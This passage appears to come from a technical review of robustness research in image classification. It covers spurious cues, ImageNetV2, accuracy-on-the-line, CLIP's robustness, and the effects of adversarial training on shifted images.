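Two later studies favour other explanations for the drop in accuracy. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) isolated the animal from its surroundings. For two CLIP models, the drop stayed at about 10% and 6% with or without the background, so the background cannot be the only cause. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes the drop to differences in viewpoint and size, and to confusion between similar animals. The photographs are unedited, so these can all vary along with the background.

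Edited pictures give better evidence that CLIP uses backgrounds. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested OpenAI's CLIP on the same birds pasted onto different scenes. CLIP correctly classified 88.3% of waterbirds on water and 70.1% on land. Wang and colleagues trained CLIP on pictures in which each class usually had its own background colour. When the captions mentioned the colour, CLIP was not noticeably less dependent on it than a model trained on labels in the ordinary way.

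A second object can act as a shortcut, just as a background can. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (2023) reports that CLIP's accuracy on baby pacifiers fell by 69.1% when there was no baby in the picture.

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tests models that answer questions about pictures. It collected questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly and used synthetic pictures to check which errors came from a spurious cue. It found 124 kinds of cue and includes 11 questions for each. The best of 15 models answered 37.1% correctly, and further training on synthetic examples raised accuracy to 78.4% on kinds of cue absent from that training. The scores are low partly because the benchmark started from questions that GPT-4o had failed, and the models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

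### Traces of editing and unsuspected cues

An edit can damage a picture and also leave behind information it was meant to remove. When Xiao and colleagues covered an object with a rectangle, the rectangle's size was still a clue to the object's class. A network trained only on objects without backgrounds classified about 23% of these covered pictures correctly, twice the rate expected from guessing.

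Newer image editors leave fewer visible traces. People who compared edited pictures for *Concept Regions Matter* rated them 4.86 out of 5 on average for preserving the main object. But a network may still react to changes in the object that people didn't notice.

The other limitation is that someone has to suspect a cue before they can edit it. The carton photographs had been in use for about ten years before ImageNet-W tested the effect of their watermark. *From What to How* (2025) finds candidate cues without guessing. It searches inside CLIP for components that contribute unexpectedly strongly to confident answers. People then inspected these components and found more than 220 failure cases, including spurious visual cues, text in pictures and ambiguous words such as "crane". An experimenter could edit those cues one at a time, but the search may have missed some.

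## Surveys of many models: does one kind of robustness predict another?

In a survey of many models, researchers run the same models on several test sets and check whether those that do well on one kind of hard image also do well on another. They don't start from a cue they suspect the models rely on. To interpret the results, they first need to know how accurate an ordinary model would be on new photographs.

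### A second test set for ImageNet

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built ImageNetV2, a new test set of 10,000 photographs, by repeating the steps used to make the original ImageNet test set. They took photographs uploaded to Flickr at about the same time as the originals, and paid crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to check the labels under the original instructions.

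Every classifier they tested lost accuracy, usually 11 to 14 percentage points. The losses were also very regular. A straight line summarised them:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

The last column of the table shows what this formula gives for five of the models.

| Model | Old test set | ImageNetV2 | Drop | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 71.8% |
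| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 66.7% |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 | 62.2% |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 42.5% |
| Fisher vectors (not a neural network) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 | 18.8% |

The formula fits the better models closely and the weakest one badly. It can't hold at every accuracy level, because it predicts a negative accuracy for any model that scores below 18% on the old set.

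Later models gained slightly more on the new photographs than on the old ones, 1.11 points for every point on the old set. If researchers had tuned their models to the old photographs over almost ten years of comparisons, later models, which had gone through more tuning, should have gained less on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were a little harder. When they built a test set from only the easiest candidates, the models scored almost exactly as they had on the old photographs.

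*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found a reason the photographs would be harder. Recht and colleagues had tried to match the two sets on selection frequency, the share of workers who agree that a photograph shows the object named in its label. But they had only about ten answers per photograph, so chance affected each measured frequency.

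If many fair coins are each flipped ten times, about one in a thousand will come up heads every time. Those coins have the same record as trick coins that always land heads, but about half of them will land tails on the next flip. In the same way, a doubtful picture can get a high selection frequency by luck. The candidates from Flickr probably included many more doubtful pictures than the original test set did, so a high selection frequency was more likely to be due to luck for a candidate than for a picture in the original test set.

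With 40 new workers per photograph, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old set and 80.7% for ImageNetV2. Engstrom and colleagues then estimated how accurate classifiers would be on ImageNetV2 if its selection frequencies matched the old set's. By their best estimate, the mismatch accounts for 8.1 points of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy, leaving 3.6 points, give or take 1.5, unexplained. This estimate depends on a statistical model of the workers' errors. Two simpler corrections, which they expect to remove too little of the drop, left 5.7 and 4.6 points. Between about half and 70% of the drop therefore seems to come from how the photographs were chosen.

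This changes how much of the remaining gap between the two test sets should be attributed to weaknesses in the classifiers. The comparison between models still holds, since all of them were evaluated on the same harder test set.

### How far the line extends

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) used more than 3,000 trained models to check for the same regularity elsewhere. They plotted accuracies on a probit scale, which replaces an accuracy p with Φ⁻¹(p), the function used in the smoothing proof. This stretches the ends of the range, so going from 84% to 97.7% covers the same distance on the plot as going from 50% to 84%.

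On that scale, a line relating accuracy on ImageNet to accuracy on ImageNetV2 fitted 219 models with an R² of 0.996. The same kind of line had an R² of 0.997 for 1,060 CIFAR-10 models tested on a newly collected version of CIFAR-10, and 0.984 for 162 satellite-image models tested on pictures from later years. Old methods such as nearest neighbours, which gives an image the label of the most similar training images, lay on the same line as deep networks. Changing a network's size, training it for longer or giving it more images of the same kind changed its accuracy on both test sets but kept it on the line.

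*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that the rate at which pairs of models give the same answer also follows a line, and uses this to predict accuracy on unlabeled shifted images.

Some shifts break the pattern. Models with 95% accuracy on tissue samples from the hospitals in their training set scored anywhere from 50%, which is chance, to 95% on samples from a new hospital. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with added random noise was also only weakly related to standard accuracy. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that wrong labels in the training set, together with many irrelevant features, can even be enough to make accuracy on shifted data fall as standard accuracy rises. Wrong labels had already made a network fragile in Nakkiran's task with black and white images. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022)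 reports such reversals in real-world data (ID and OOD mean in-distribution and out-of-distribution, or unshifted and shifted). The line describes many test sets well, but researchers need to check whether it holds for each new one.

### Effective and relative robustness

Where a line does hold, it gives the accuracy to expect from an ordinary model. Taori and colleagues call this the baseline, β, and measure a model by how far it rises above it:

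effective robustness = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

Here acc₁ is the model's accuracy on the standard test set and acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted one. The fit for β uses only models not trained for robustness.

Their example has two models. One scores 80% on the standard set and 75% on the shifted set, and the other scores 90% and 76%. The second is more accurate on both sets, but it loses 14 points to the shift while the first loses 5. Suppose, using invented baseline values, that ordinary models with standard accuracies of 80% and 90% score 68% and 80% on the shifted set. The first model then has an effective robustness of +7 points and the second has −4.

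A high effective robustness can still be a bad bargain. Imagine that someone produced the first model by applying a new training method to the second. Effective robustness has gone up by 11 points, yet the model now gets 75% of the shifted photographs right instead of 76%. Taori and colleagues therefore add a second measure:

relative robustness = acc₂ with the method − acc₂ without it

In the example it is −1 point. A training method is worth having, in their view, only if both measures are positive.

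### 204 models in 213 conditions

Taori and colleagues applied these measures to 204 ImageNet models, including 78 ordinary ones, 86 that used a method meant to increase robustness, and 30 trained on far more data. They tested the models in 213 conditions. The synthetic shifts included 38 kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise and simulated fog, and adversarial perturbations from projected gradient descent with ℓ∞ budgets of 0.5/255 and 2/255. The natural shifts included ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, video frames, and ImageNet-A, whose scores curve too sharply for a single line to fit.

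Many models did better on the synthetic shifts than their standard accuracy would predict, but this barely predicted their effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Excluding ordinary models, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to image corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial attacks. At a correlation of 0.24, one measure accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other.

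These correlations are low partly because there was so little effective robustness to predict. Among models more accurate than a ResNet-50, the best effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was about 2 points, and a score on 10,000 photographs has a margin of error of up to 1 point. Nearly every model falls on the line, so the remaining scatter is largely noise and would not correlate well with anything. A firmer finding is that the 86 models with robustness methods showed hardly any gain on new photographs.

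The averages may also hide differences between types and strengths of corruption. *CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests more than 40 classifiers on changes such as snow that grow gradually stronger, found that the ranking of models can depend on how strong the change is. Taori and colleagues allow that particular corruptions may predict results on the new photographs better than the average does. Brightness changes and blur correlated more strongly with those results than most other corruptions did.

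Only more training data helped on several natural shifts, and it did so unevenly. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points on ImageNetV2, and some networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures had 1.5. A ResNet-101 trained on 300 million pictures from a private Google collection had −0.23. When Taori and colleagues trained networks on random fractions of ImageNet as small as 1/32, accuracy fell but effective robustness stayed the same. So the number of pictures can't be the whole explanation, at least for collections no larger than ImageNet.

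### Where adversarial training did help

Neighbouring frames of a video look nearly identical to people, but a classifier may label one correctly and the next wrongly. Taori and colleagues scored each model on the frame it classified worst among those just before and after a chosen frame. This resembles an adversarial attack, except that all the candidate images are real video frames. If adversarial training helps on any natural images, these frames are the most likely ones.

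Adversarial robustness did carry over to video in one sense. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on the first of two video sets and 4.9 on the second. But their relative robustness, measured for ResNet-50 models, averaged −8.5 points on the first set and −0.7 on the second. The two results are consistent because adversarial training lowers standard accuracy, which lowers the baseline for effective robustness. If both averages for the first set came from the same models, the baseline must have fallen by about 15 points, and the models made up less than 7 of them. They were steadier from frame to frame than ordinary networks but still got more of the worst frames wrong.

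Results were better on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. One adversarially trained network, with extra layers to remove noise from its internal activity, had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7, so here adversarial training improved accuracy on images that no attack had altered. Another network, trained with AdvProp, a milder use of adversarial examples, had an effective robustness of 7.5 points and an accuracy of 57.8%, the highest on ImageNet-R of any model trained without extra data.

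In this survey, robustness against perturbations carried over to some artistic renditions, partly to video frames, and hardly at all to new ordinary photographs. However, most of the models in the survey date from before 2021, and a new type of model soon gave different results on natural shifts.

### CLIP rises above the line

The new type of model was CLIP. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) notes that CLIP's accuracy falls by only about 6 points from ImageNet to ImageNetV2, compared with 12 for most models trained on ImageNet. CLIP models also lie well above the baseline on ObjectNet, ImageNet-R and a set of black-and-white sketches. No method in the earlier survey came close to doing this on so many sets.

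CLIP differs from ordinary classifiers in several ways, and Fang and colleagues tried to separate their effects. They considered the number and kind of training pictures, the captions used in training, the written class descriptions CLIP uses when tested, and the contrastive loss, which rewards a model for matching each picture with its own caption.

To test whether language makes models robust, they found the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They then trained one network on the photographs with this text, as CLIP does, and another with ordinary class labels. If language helped, the first network should have risen above the line, but both stayed roughly on it.

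A second experiment removed the captions from a collection where CLIP-style training does work well, 15 million pictures from Flickr. Fang and colleagues first trained a network on the pictures alone. They then labelled each picture whose caption contained the name of an ImageNet class, and trained the network further on those labels. This method needs no language model, only a text search. The resulting network was about as accurate as one trained CLIP-style on the same pictures. They conclude that the variety of the pictures is the main cause, and that captions help indirectly by letting people train on varied pictures without having to label them.

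In the first experiment, the best network trained on the Flickr text had only 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet, far below the CLIP models whose robustness needed explaining. Language might matter more at a larger scale than the experiment reached. Still, the experiment held the pictures fixed and changed only the text, which few studies of CLIP had done.

### Variety, or a glimpse of the answers?

If variety is the cause, that may be only because a collection of hundreds of millions of web pictures includes some very like those in the test sets.

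Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, found that LAION-400M contained near duplicates of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white sketches, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's own training set. They also used CLIP's internal representations to measure how similar each sketch was to its closest neighbour in the training data. CLIP correctly classified 35% of the sketches with no close neighbour and up to 69% of those with a duplicate.

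That difference doesn't settle the matter, because sketches that people copy all over the web may also be clearer or more typical drawings. So Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed the similar pictures and trained CLIP again:

1. For each test image, find the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set and note the similarity, say 0.6.
2. Remove every LAION picture whose similarity to that test image is above 0.6.
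3. Repeat for the whole test set. No test image now has a closer match in LAION than it has in ImageNet.
4. Train a new CLIP model on what is left and test it.

Accuracy dropped on some test sets but stayed high overall, so close matches explain part of CLIP's advantage but not most of it. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also discarded the three-quarters of LAION's pictures least like the test sets, and a CLIP model trained on the remaining 100 million was about as accurate as one trained on all of them.

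The procedure removes individual pictures but not whole styles. A model can still learn what sketches look like from thousands of other sketches, while an ImageNet model sees very few. Researchers would need to test CLIP on kinds of images that aren't on the web to find out whether it copes with unfamiliar images or has already seen something like most of the images it is tested on.

### Distortions that are new even to web-trained models

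For years the usual test of robustness to corruption was ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs with added noise, blur, weather effects and compression damage. These were new to a model trained on clean photographs. They are not new to one trained on the web, where blurred and badly compressed pictures are common. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, therefore designed six distortions so artificial that web pictures should rarely show them:

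- a mosaic that rebuilds the photograph from small unrelated pictures of similar colour
- "glitches" that shift strips of the image and separate its colours
- bent vertical lines that replace the image's local detail
- overlapping geometric shapes
- stickers cut from other images
- a checkerboard of lighter and darker squares

Each distortion has five strengths, and the photographs belong to 16 broad classes such as dog, boat and chair. LAION-C is much farther from LAION's pictures than ImageNet-C is (an FID of about 70 compared with 40).

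LAION-C separates models that the old set no longer could. Across nine models trained on the same web collection, scores on LAION-C had a standard deviation of about 27%, compared with roughly 10% on other common test sets. One large CLIP model, trained further on ImageNet, correctly identified 99.8% of undistorted photographs but only 24.6% of those with stickers and 45.2% of the mosaics. Further training on the six distortions raised the last two scores to 67.4% and 80.6%, so the distorted pictures still held enough information to identify most of the objects.

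Nineteen people took the same test in a laboratory, viewing each picture for 2.5 seconds. The best models roughly matched the best person on mosaics, glitches and vertical lines, although people still did better at the strongest level of vertical lines. The best models were far ahead on stickers, shapes and checkerboards. A few years earlier, people had easily beaten every model on distorted pictures.

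This is good evidence that web-trained models have become better at handling some things they have not seen. The comparison with people is less exact, because it sets the best of 58 models against the best of 19 people, and the models had trained on ImageNet, the source of the photographs. Models and people also made rather different mistakes. Agreement between their errors ranged from 0 to 0.4, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. All six distortions are synthetic, so given Taori and colleagues' results, a high score here may not mean a high score on unfamiliar photographs.

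### Does resistance to perturbations survive a shift?

Even if adversarial robustness doesn't help a model classify new photographs, it might still protect the model from attacks on them. Most defence trials can't test this because they attack images from the same source as the training set. In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) attacked 706 models, nearly all adversarially trained, on both images from the training source and shifted images. They used 23 shifts: 15 kinds of corruption and eight natural test sets, four for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet. For speed, they used the MM5 attack, which gives results similar to AutoAttack's in about a thirtieth of the time.

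Accuracy under attack fell by an average of 18 points for CIFAR-10 models with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and by 27 points for ImageNet models with a budget of 4/255. The table shows some of the CIFAR-10 models. The shifted scores give equal weight to corruptions and natural shifts.

| CIFAR-10 model | Clean accuracy, usual images | Clean accuracy, shifted images | Accuracy under attack, usual images | Accuracy under attack, shifted images |
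|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked under attack on usual images | 93.2% | 76.0% | 70.7% | 44.4% |
| TRADES, 2019 | 84.9% | 66.5% | 52.6% | 31.6% |
| Basic adversarial training, ResNet18 | 83.4% | 64.6% | 49.4% | 30.2% |
| CARD-Deck, built to resist corruption | 96.5% | 83.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| PLAT, built to resist corruption | 94.7% | 80.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Part of the loss under attack is unavoidable, since the model misclassifies some shifted images even without an attack. But protection against the attack also weakens. The highest-ranked model withstood the attack on 76% of the usual images it could classify, and on only 58% of the shifted images it could classify.

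Li, Wang and colleagues point out that the more robust models lose more points under a shift, and interpret this as diminishing returns. But these models lose more points because they start with higher accuracy, and the pattern disappears when the loss is measured as a proportion of the starting value. Under the shift, the first three models in the table keep between 60 and 63% of their accuracy under attack, and the best of them keeps the most.

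For most of the shifts, accuracy under attack on the usual images predicted accuracy under attack on the shifted ones, with an R² above 0.9. Ranking defences on ordinary test images is therefore usually a good guide to how they rank on shifted ones. The prediction was weaker for some shifts, especially noise, fog, contrast and ImageNet-A. One defence lost 46 points under added noise, compared with an average loss of 9.

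Among the CIFAR-10 models, accuracy under attack did not predict clean accuracy on shifted images, and clean accuracy did not predict accuracy under attack on shifted images. Both relations were weak among the ImageNet models. CARD-Deck and PLAT, in the last two rows of the table, came from the top of a leaderboard for corrupted images. Both have higher clean accuracy on shifted images than any of the adversarially trained models above them, but almost no resistance to attack.

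Resistance to one kind of attack was also a poor predictor of resistance to some others. Models that did well at one ℓ∞ budget also did well at larger budgets and under the ℓ2 norm. But on CIFAR-10, this robustness had almost no correlation with robustness to two attacks that aren't limited by a pixel norm, one of which bends the image slightly.

Li, Wang and colleagues extended their lines to a hypothetical model with perfect accuracy under attack on the usual images. It would score only 66% on shifted CIFAR-10 images and 43% on shifted ImageNet images. This extrapolation is less reliable than the rest of the survey, because no model is close to 100% and the ceiling depends on drawing a straight line through raw percentages. On Miller and colleagues' probit scale, any rising line that reaches 100% on one axis also reaches it on the other, so there would be no ceiling. Within the range that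 present methods can reach, the lines show that little progress carries over to shifted images. For fog on ImageNet, 10 more points of accuracy under attack on the usual images came with about 1 more point on the foggy ones.

### Why these correlations don't establish a cause

The models in a survey differ in size, design, training data and much else, and any of these could raise two scores together. Suppose a small network and a large one both go through adversarial training, with these invented results:

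| Network | Robust accuracy after adversarial training | Accuracy on new photographs, before | Accuracy on new photographs, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 40% | 55% | 50% |
| Large | 60% | 70% | 65% |

In a survey of the two trained networks, the larger one would have higher robust accuracy, by 20 points, and higher accuracy on new photographs, by 15 points. This correlation comes from the difference in size. Adversarial training made both networks less accurate on new photographs, so a developer who relied on the correlation to improve that accuracy would choose the wrong method.

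Effective robustness controls for standard accuracy, which is one such common cause, but not for the others. For example, Taori and colleagues found that robustness to blur and to brightness changes was among the better predictors of robustness on new photographs, but models trained on blurred or brightened images had no substantial effective robustness on those photographs.

Conversely, a correlation near zero, such as the −0.05 for adversarial attacks, could hide a real benefit if the adversarially trained networks were also worse in some unrelated way. Many of the 204 models are also versions of the same ResNet-50 trained on the same photographs, so the full set provides far fewer than 204 independent pieces of evidence.

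Surveys are better at refuting general claims than at showing the effect of a particular change. One model with 83.5% accuracy on shifted images and 0.5% under attack is enough to show that robustness to shifted images does not guarantee robustness to attack. Measuring the effect of a change requires training the same network with and without it, as Fang and colleagues did when they trained one network on captions and another on labels for the same photographs.

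## Training experiments: what one change does on new kinds of images

In a training experiment, researchers change one thing, keep everything else the same, and compare the two resulting networks on images that neither has seen. Unlike in a survey, any difference must come from that change or from chance. Training starts from random values, so even two runs with the same setup rarely score exactly the same. The result holds only for the network and settings tested. With adversarial training, for example, a different network design or a smaller perturbation budget can turn a loss in accuracy into a gain.

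### Ways to change a ResNet-50, tested on ImageNet-A

Hendrycks and colleagues started from the newly trained ResNet-50 that got 2.17% of their filtered photographs right, and tried changes to its training, its data and its design. The last column gives their percentages as numbers of photographs.

| Change | ImageNet-A accuracy | Correct, out of 7,500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.17% | 163 |
| Pretraining on Places365, a collection of scenes | 1.56% | 117 |
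| Adversarial training | 1.68% | 126 |
| Adding photographs repainted in the style of artworks | 2.30% | 173 |
| Cutout: hide a random part of each training image | 4.4% | 330 |
| Mixup: blend two images and their labels | 6.6% | 495 |
| CutMix: paste part of one image into another | 7.3% | 548 |
| Pretraining on ImageNet-21K | 11.41% | 856 |
| Res2Net blocks in place of the usual ones | 14.59% | 1,094 |

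The adversarially trained network got 37 fewer photographs right than the baseline. On 7,500 images, that difference is barely larger than chance would produce, even before counting the variation between training runs. Hendrycks and colleagues also took this network from another team, so it may have differed from the baseline in more than adversarial training. The result is weak evidence of harm and shows no benefit. Training on repainted photographs can make a network prefer shape to texture, but here it added only about ten correct answers.

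ImageNet-21K has about 14 million images, roughly ten times as many as standard ImageNet, and it produced the largest gain of any change that left the model's design alone. But a very small improvement in general accuracy can produce a gain on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues found that, above ResNet-50's level, each extra point on ordinary photographs goes with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. At that rate, an improvement of about 0.6 points on ordinary photographs would account for all of CutMix's gain, and 1.2 points would account for ImageNet-21K's. These changes may therefore have raised the ImageNet-A score by improving accuracy in general, rather than by helping with difficult photographs in particular.

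Hendrycks and colleagues also trained the baseline network further on 80% of ImageNet-A, about 30 photographs per class. Its accuracy on the other 20% stayed below 2%. The photographs are probably hard for many different reasons, because if they were all hard for the same reason, training on some should have helped with the others. Thirty photographs per class may also be too few to learn from.

### Adversarial examples as extra training images

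Adversarial training seems to work better when the adversarial examples supplement the clean images without affecting how the network processes the clean ones. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019) introduced AdvProp, which does this by changing the network's batch normalisation layers. A batch normalisation layer subtracts from each internal number its average over the current batch of images, then divides by the standard deviation.

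Suppose one internal number is 1 and 3 for two clean images, and 5 and 7 for two adversarial ones. Normalised on their own, the clean values become −1 and +1. Normalised together with the adversarial values, they become −1.34 and −0.45, so they are closer together and both negative. The later layers then learn from clean images whose values depend on which adversarial examples happened to share the batch. AdvProp keeps two sets of averages and standard deviations:

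1. Take a batch of clean images and compute adversarial examples for them, using the auxiliary set.
2. Run the clean images through the network with the main set and the adversarial ones with the auxiliary set.
3. Add the two losses and update the parameters, nearly all of which both kinds of image share.
4. After training, discard the auxiliary set.

Xie and colleagues tested this on EfficientNets, a family of networks numbered by size from B0 to B7, with perturbation budgets of up to 4 brightness steps.

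| Network | ImageNet, ordinary training | ImageNet, AdvProp | ImageNet-A, ordinary training | ImageNet-A, AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B3 | 81.7% | 81.9% | 17.9% | 18.0% |
| EfficientNet-B5 | 83.7% | 84.3% | 29.4% | 34.4% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.5% | 85.2% | 37.7% | 44.7% |

AdvProp raised B7's score on ImageNet-A by 7 points, but raised the scores of the five smallest networks by only 0.1 to 1.5 points.

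Moving from B5 to B7 with ordinary training adds 0.8 points on ImageNet and 8.3 on ImageNet-A. Training B7 with AdvProp adds a further 0.7 and 7.0 points, almost the same ratio. These few networks suggest that AdvProp improved B7 on hard photographs by about as much as any other improvement in ImageNet accuracy would have, and so added little or no effective robustness there. On artistic renditions, however, Taori and colleagues found AdvProp well above the baseline.

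The separate normalisation seems to matter. When Xie and colleagues trained B7 on the same mixture with only one set of statistics, it reached 85.1% on ImageNet, almost as high as with AdvProp, but only 40.4% on ImageNet-A. The network's design also matters. Mixing in adversarial examples without AdvProp lowered the ImageNet accuracy of four ResNets by 1.4 to 3.2 points, whereas AdvProp raised it by 0.4 to 0.8 points.

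AdvProp's gains over ordinary training depend on extra computation as well as on the adversarial examples. With a five-step attack, each training step needs about seven passes through the network instead of one. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reports that performance dropped sharply when AdvProp was limited to the same amount of computation as ordinary training.

### Smaller perturbation budgets

Earlier studies had mostly concluded that adversarial training doesn't help with blur, noise and similar corruptions. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, point out that those studies used networks trained with perturbation budgets chosen to resist attacks. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with different ℓ∞ budgets and tested them on 15 kinds of corruption. Ordinary training gave 74.6% accuracy on the corrupted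 images, a budget of 1/255 gave 82.7%, and the usual 8/255 gave 73.8%. The larger budget lowers accuracy on clean images so much that the benefit disappears.

They ran the same comparison on ImageNet-100, which has a tenth of ImageNet's classes and much larger images than CIFAR-10. The table gives the best budget they found for each norm.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, corrupted | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, corrupted |
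|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1% | 74.6% | 86.6% | 47.5% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 93.3% | 82.7% | 86.5% | 47.7% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 93.6% | 83.4% | 86.3% | 48.4% |
| AugMix with a consistency penalty | 95.0% | 88.6% | 88.4% | 59.3% |

The gain was 8 points on CIFAR-10 but less than 1 point on ImageNet-100. AugMix, which trains on mixtures of differently altered copies of each image, did better on both sets without any attack.

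The CIFAR-10 result is still surprising, because the corruptions change an image about ten times as much, in the ℓ2 norm, as the adversarial training did. Kireev and colleagues compared adversarial training with training on random noise. A network trained only on noisy images was most accurate near the noise level used in training and less accurate on cleaner images, as if it had become specialized to that amount of noise. Adversarial training did not have this effect. It raised average accuracy in all four groups of corruptions (noise, blur, weather and digital damage), although accuracy fell on two individual corruptions, fog and contrast. Training on noise reduced accuracy on weather and digital damage.

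On CIFAR-10, AdvProp scored 82.9% on corrupted images, about the same as adversarial training with a small ℓ∞ budget and one set of batch-norm statistics. Its separate statistics therefore added little accuracy on corrupted images, though it was 1.4 points more accurate on clean ones. Gains on synthetic corruptions may not carry over to new photographs.

### More weight on the background

Adversarial training can also strengthen a shortcut. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, explain how with a linear model that predicts a number y as θ·x. Some of its inputs determine the answer, as an object's own features do, while others only tend to accompany it, as a background does. If an attacker can change x by up to ε in the ℓp norm, the largest error the attacker can cause is

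|y − θ·x| + ε‖θ‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The second term depends only on the weights. For an ℓ2 attack, it is ε times their ℓ2 norm, and for an ℓ∞ attack it is ε times the sum of their absolute values.

Suppose a linear model has one object input and one background input, both always equal to the correct output on clean data. The weights (1, 0), which ignore the background, and (0.5, 0.5), which use it, are then equally accurate. An ℓ2 attack can cause an error of ε with the first pair but only 0.71ε with the second, because it has to split its perturbation between two inputs. Training against ℓ2 attacks therefore favours using the background. An ℓ∞ attack can change both inputs by the full ε, so it can cause an error of ε with either pair. But if the background input is instead three times the correct output, the weights (0, 1/3) are also accurate on clean data and limit the error to ε/3,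 so training against ℓ∞ attacks favours the background too.

To see whether real networks behave this way, Moayeri and colleagues tested 20 adversarially trained ResNets, covering two sizes, two attack norms and five attack budgets. They used Xiao and colleagues' pasted images to compare accuracy on backgrounds from the right class with accuracy on random backgrounds. The gap was larger than for ordinary networks in nine of the ten networks trained with ℓ2 attacks and five of the ten trained with ℓ∞ attacks. Random backgrounds removed 18.9% of the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained with an ℓ2 budget of 5, compared with 9.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

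They found a similar pattern on Waterbirds, a set of images of birds pasted onto land or water. They retrained each network's last layer on pictures in which 95% of the birds had the expected background. When the background was misleading, all ten ℓ2 networks and six of the ten ℓ∞ networks lost more accuracy than ordinary networks. The ℓ∞ count alone could be due to chance, but the gap tended to grow with the budget in both norms, which chance would not explain.

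Moayeri and colleagues' evidence from unedited photographs is less convincing. Adversarially trained networks kept a smaller fraction of their ImageNet accuracy on ObjectNet than ordinary ones did, and they treat this fraction as a correction for lower standard accuracy. It is a poor correction, because we would expect a less accurate network to keep a smaller fraction anyway. In Taesiri and colleagues' tests, AlexNet kept 25% and ResNet-50 kept 48%, although neither had adversarial training. ObjectNet also varies other things besides the background.

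In a last experiment, Moayeri and colleagues tested the reverse effect, of shortcuts on robustness. They gave CIFAR-10 images a slight red or green tint that partly predicted the class, and trained networks on them without any attack. When the test images had the same tints, a stronger link between tint and class raised accuracy under attack, by up to four times as much as it raised clean accuracy. This shows that a shortcut can make a network harder to fool, which does not fit well with the idea that adversarial perturbations work mainly by altering shortcuts. If they did, reliance on shortcuts and vulnerability to attack should fall together. Different shortcuts may have opposite effects, because an attacker can easily erase a fine pattern but not a whole background.

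### Perturbations that training left out

Networks trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks tend to resist ℓ2 attacks too, but can still fail when an attack bends or rotates the image. According to Kireev and colleagues, *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* found that training with norm-limited perturbations can help against elastic distortions and adversarial JPEG damage, but sometimes makes a network easier to fool with another kind of perturbation.

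*TaFD* (Xie, He and Fang, 2026) covers defending one network against several kinds of attack. The table shows its results for three defences of a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10. PUAT trains on adversarial images from a generator, not on the listed attacks themselves. The other two defences train on all the listed attacks. The colour attack, ACE, changes colours across the whole picture, and the spatial attack, StAdv, bends the picture.

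| Defence | Clean | ℓ∞ attack, 8/255 | ℓ2 attack, 0.5 | Colour attack | Spatial attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUAT | 79.3% | 25.5% | 54.3% | 1.2% | 3.6% |
| Average loss over all attacks | 92.1% | 19.5% | 50.7% | 59.8% | 40.6% |
| TaFD | 93.5% | 33.3% | 51.0% | 67.5% | 41.1% |

PUAT withstands the ℓ2 attack on more than half of the images and the colour attack on almost none. Colour attacks can change an image much more than norm-limited attacks, so the difference reflects the size of the change as well as its kind. The low scores on the colour attack still fit the earlier findings, though they come from only one defence.

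Training against every kind of attack at once creates another problem, because defending against one kind can weaken the defence against another. Two defences, RAMP and MNG, were each trained on both ℓ∞ and colour attacks. On CIFAR-100, RAMP kept 25.5% accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack but 2.9% under the colour attack, while MNG kept 4.7% and 30.3% respectively. According to Xie, He and Fang, the conflict arises because a network needs a small gradient overall to resist small pixel changes, but needs a gradient with no component in the directions that alter colour to resist colour changes.

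Suppose an image can change in only two ways, with colour on the first axis and shape on the second, and that telling two classes apart requires a gradient g with 3g₁ + 4g₂ = 25. The shortest such gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5. A network that ignores colour has g₁ = 0, so its gradient must be (0, 6.25). This is 25% longer, so a small pixel change can change the network's output more.

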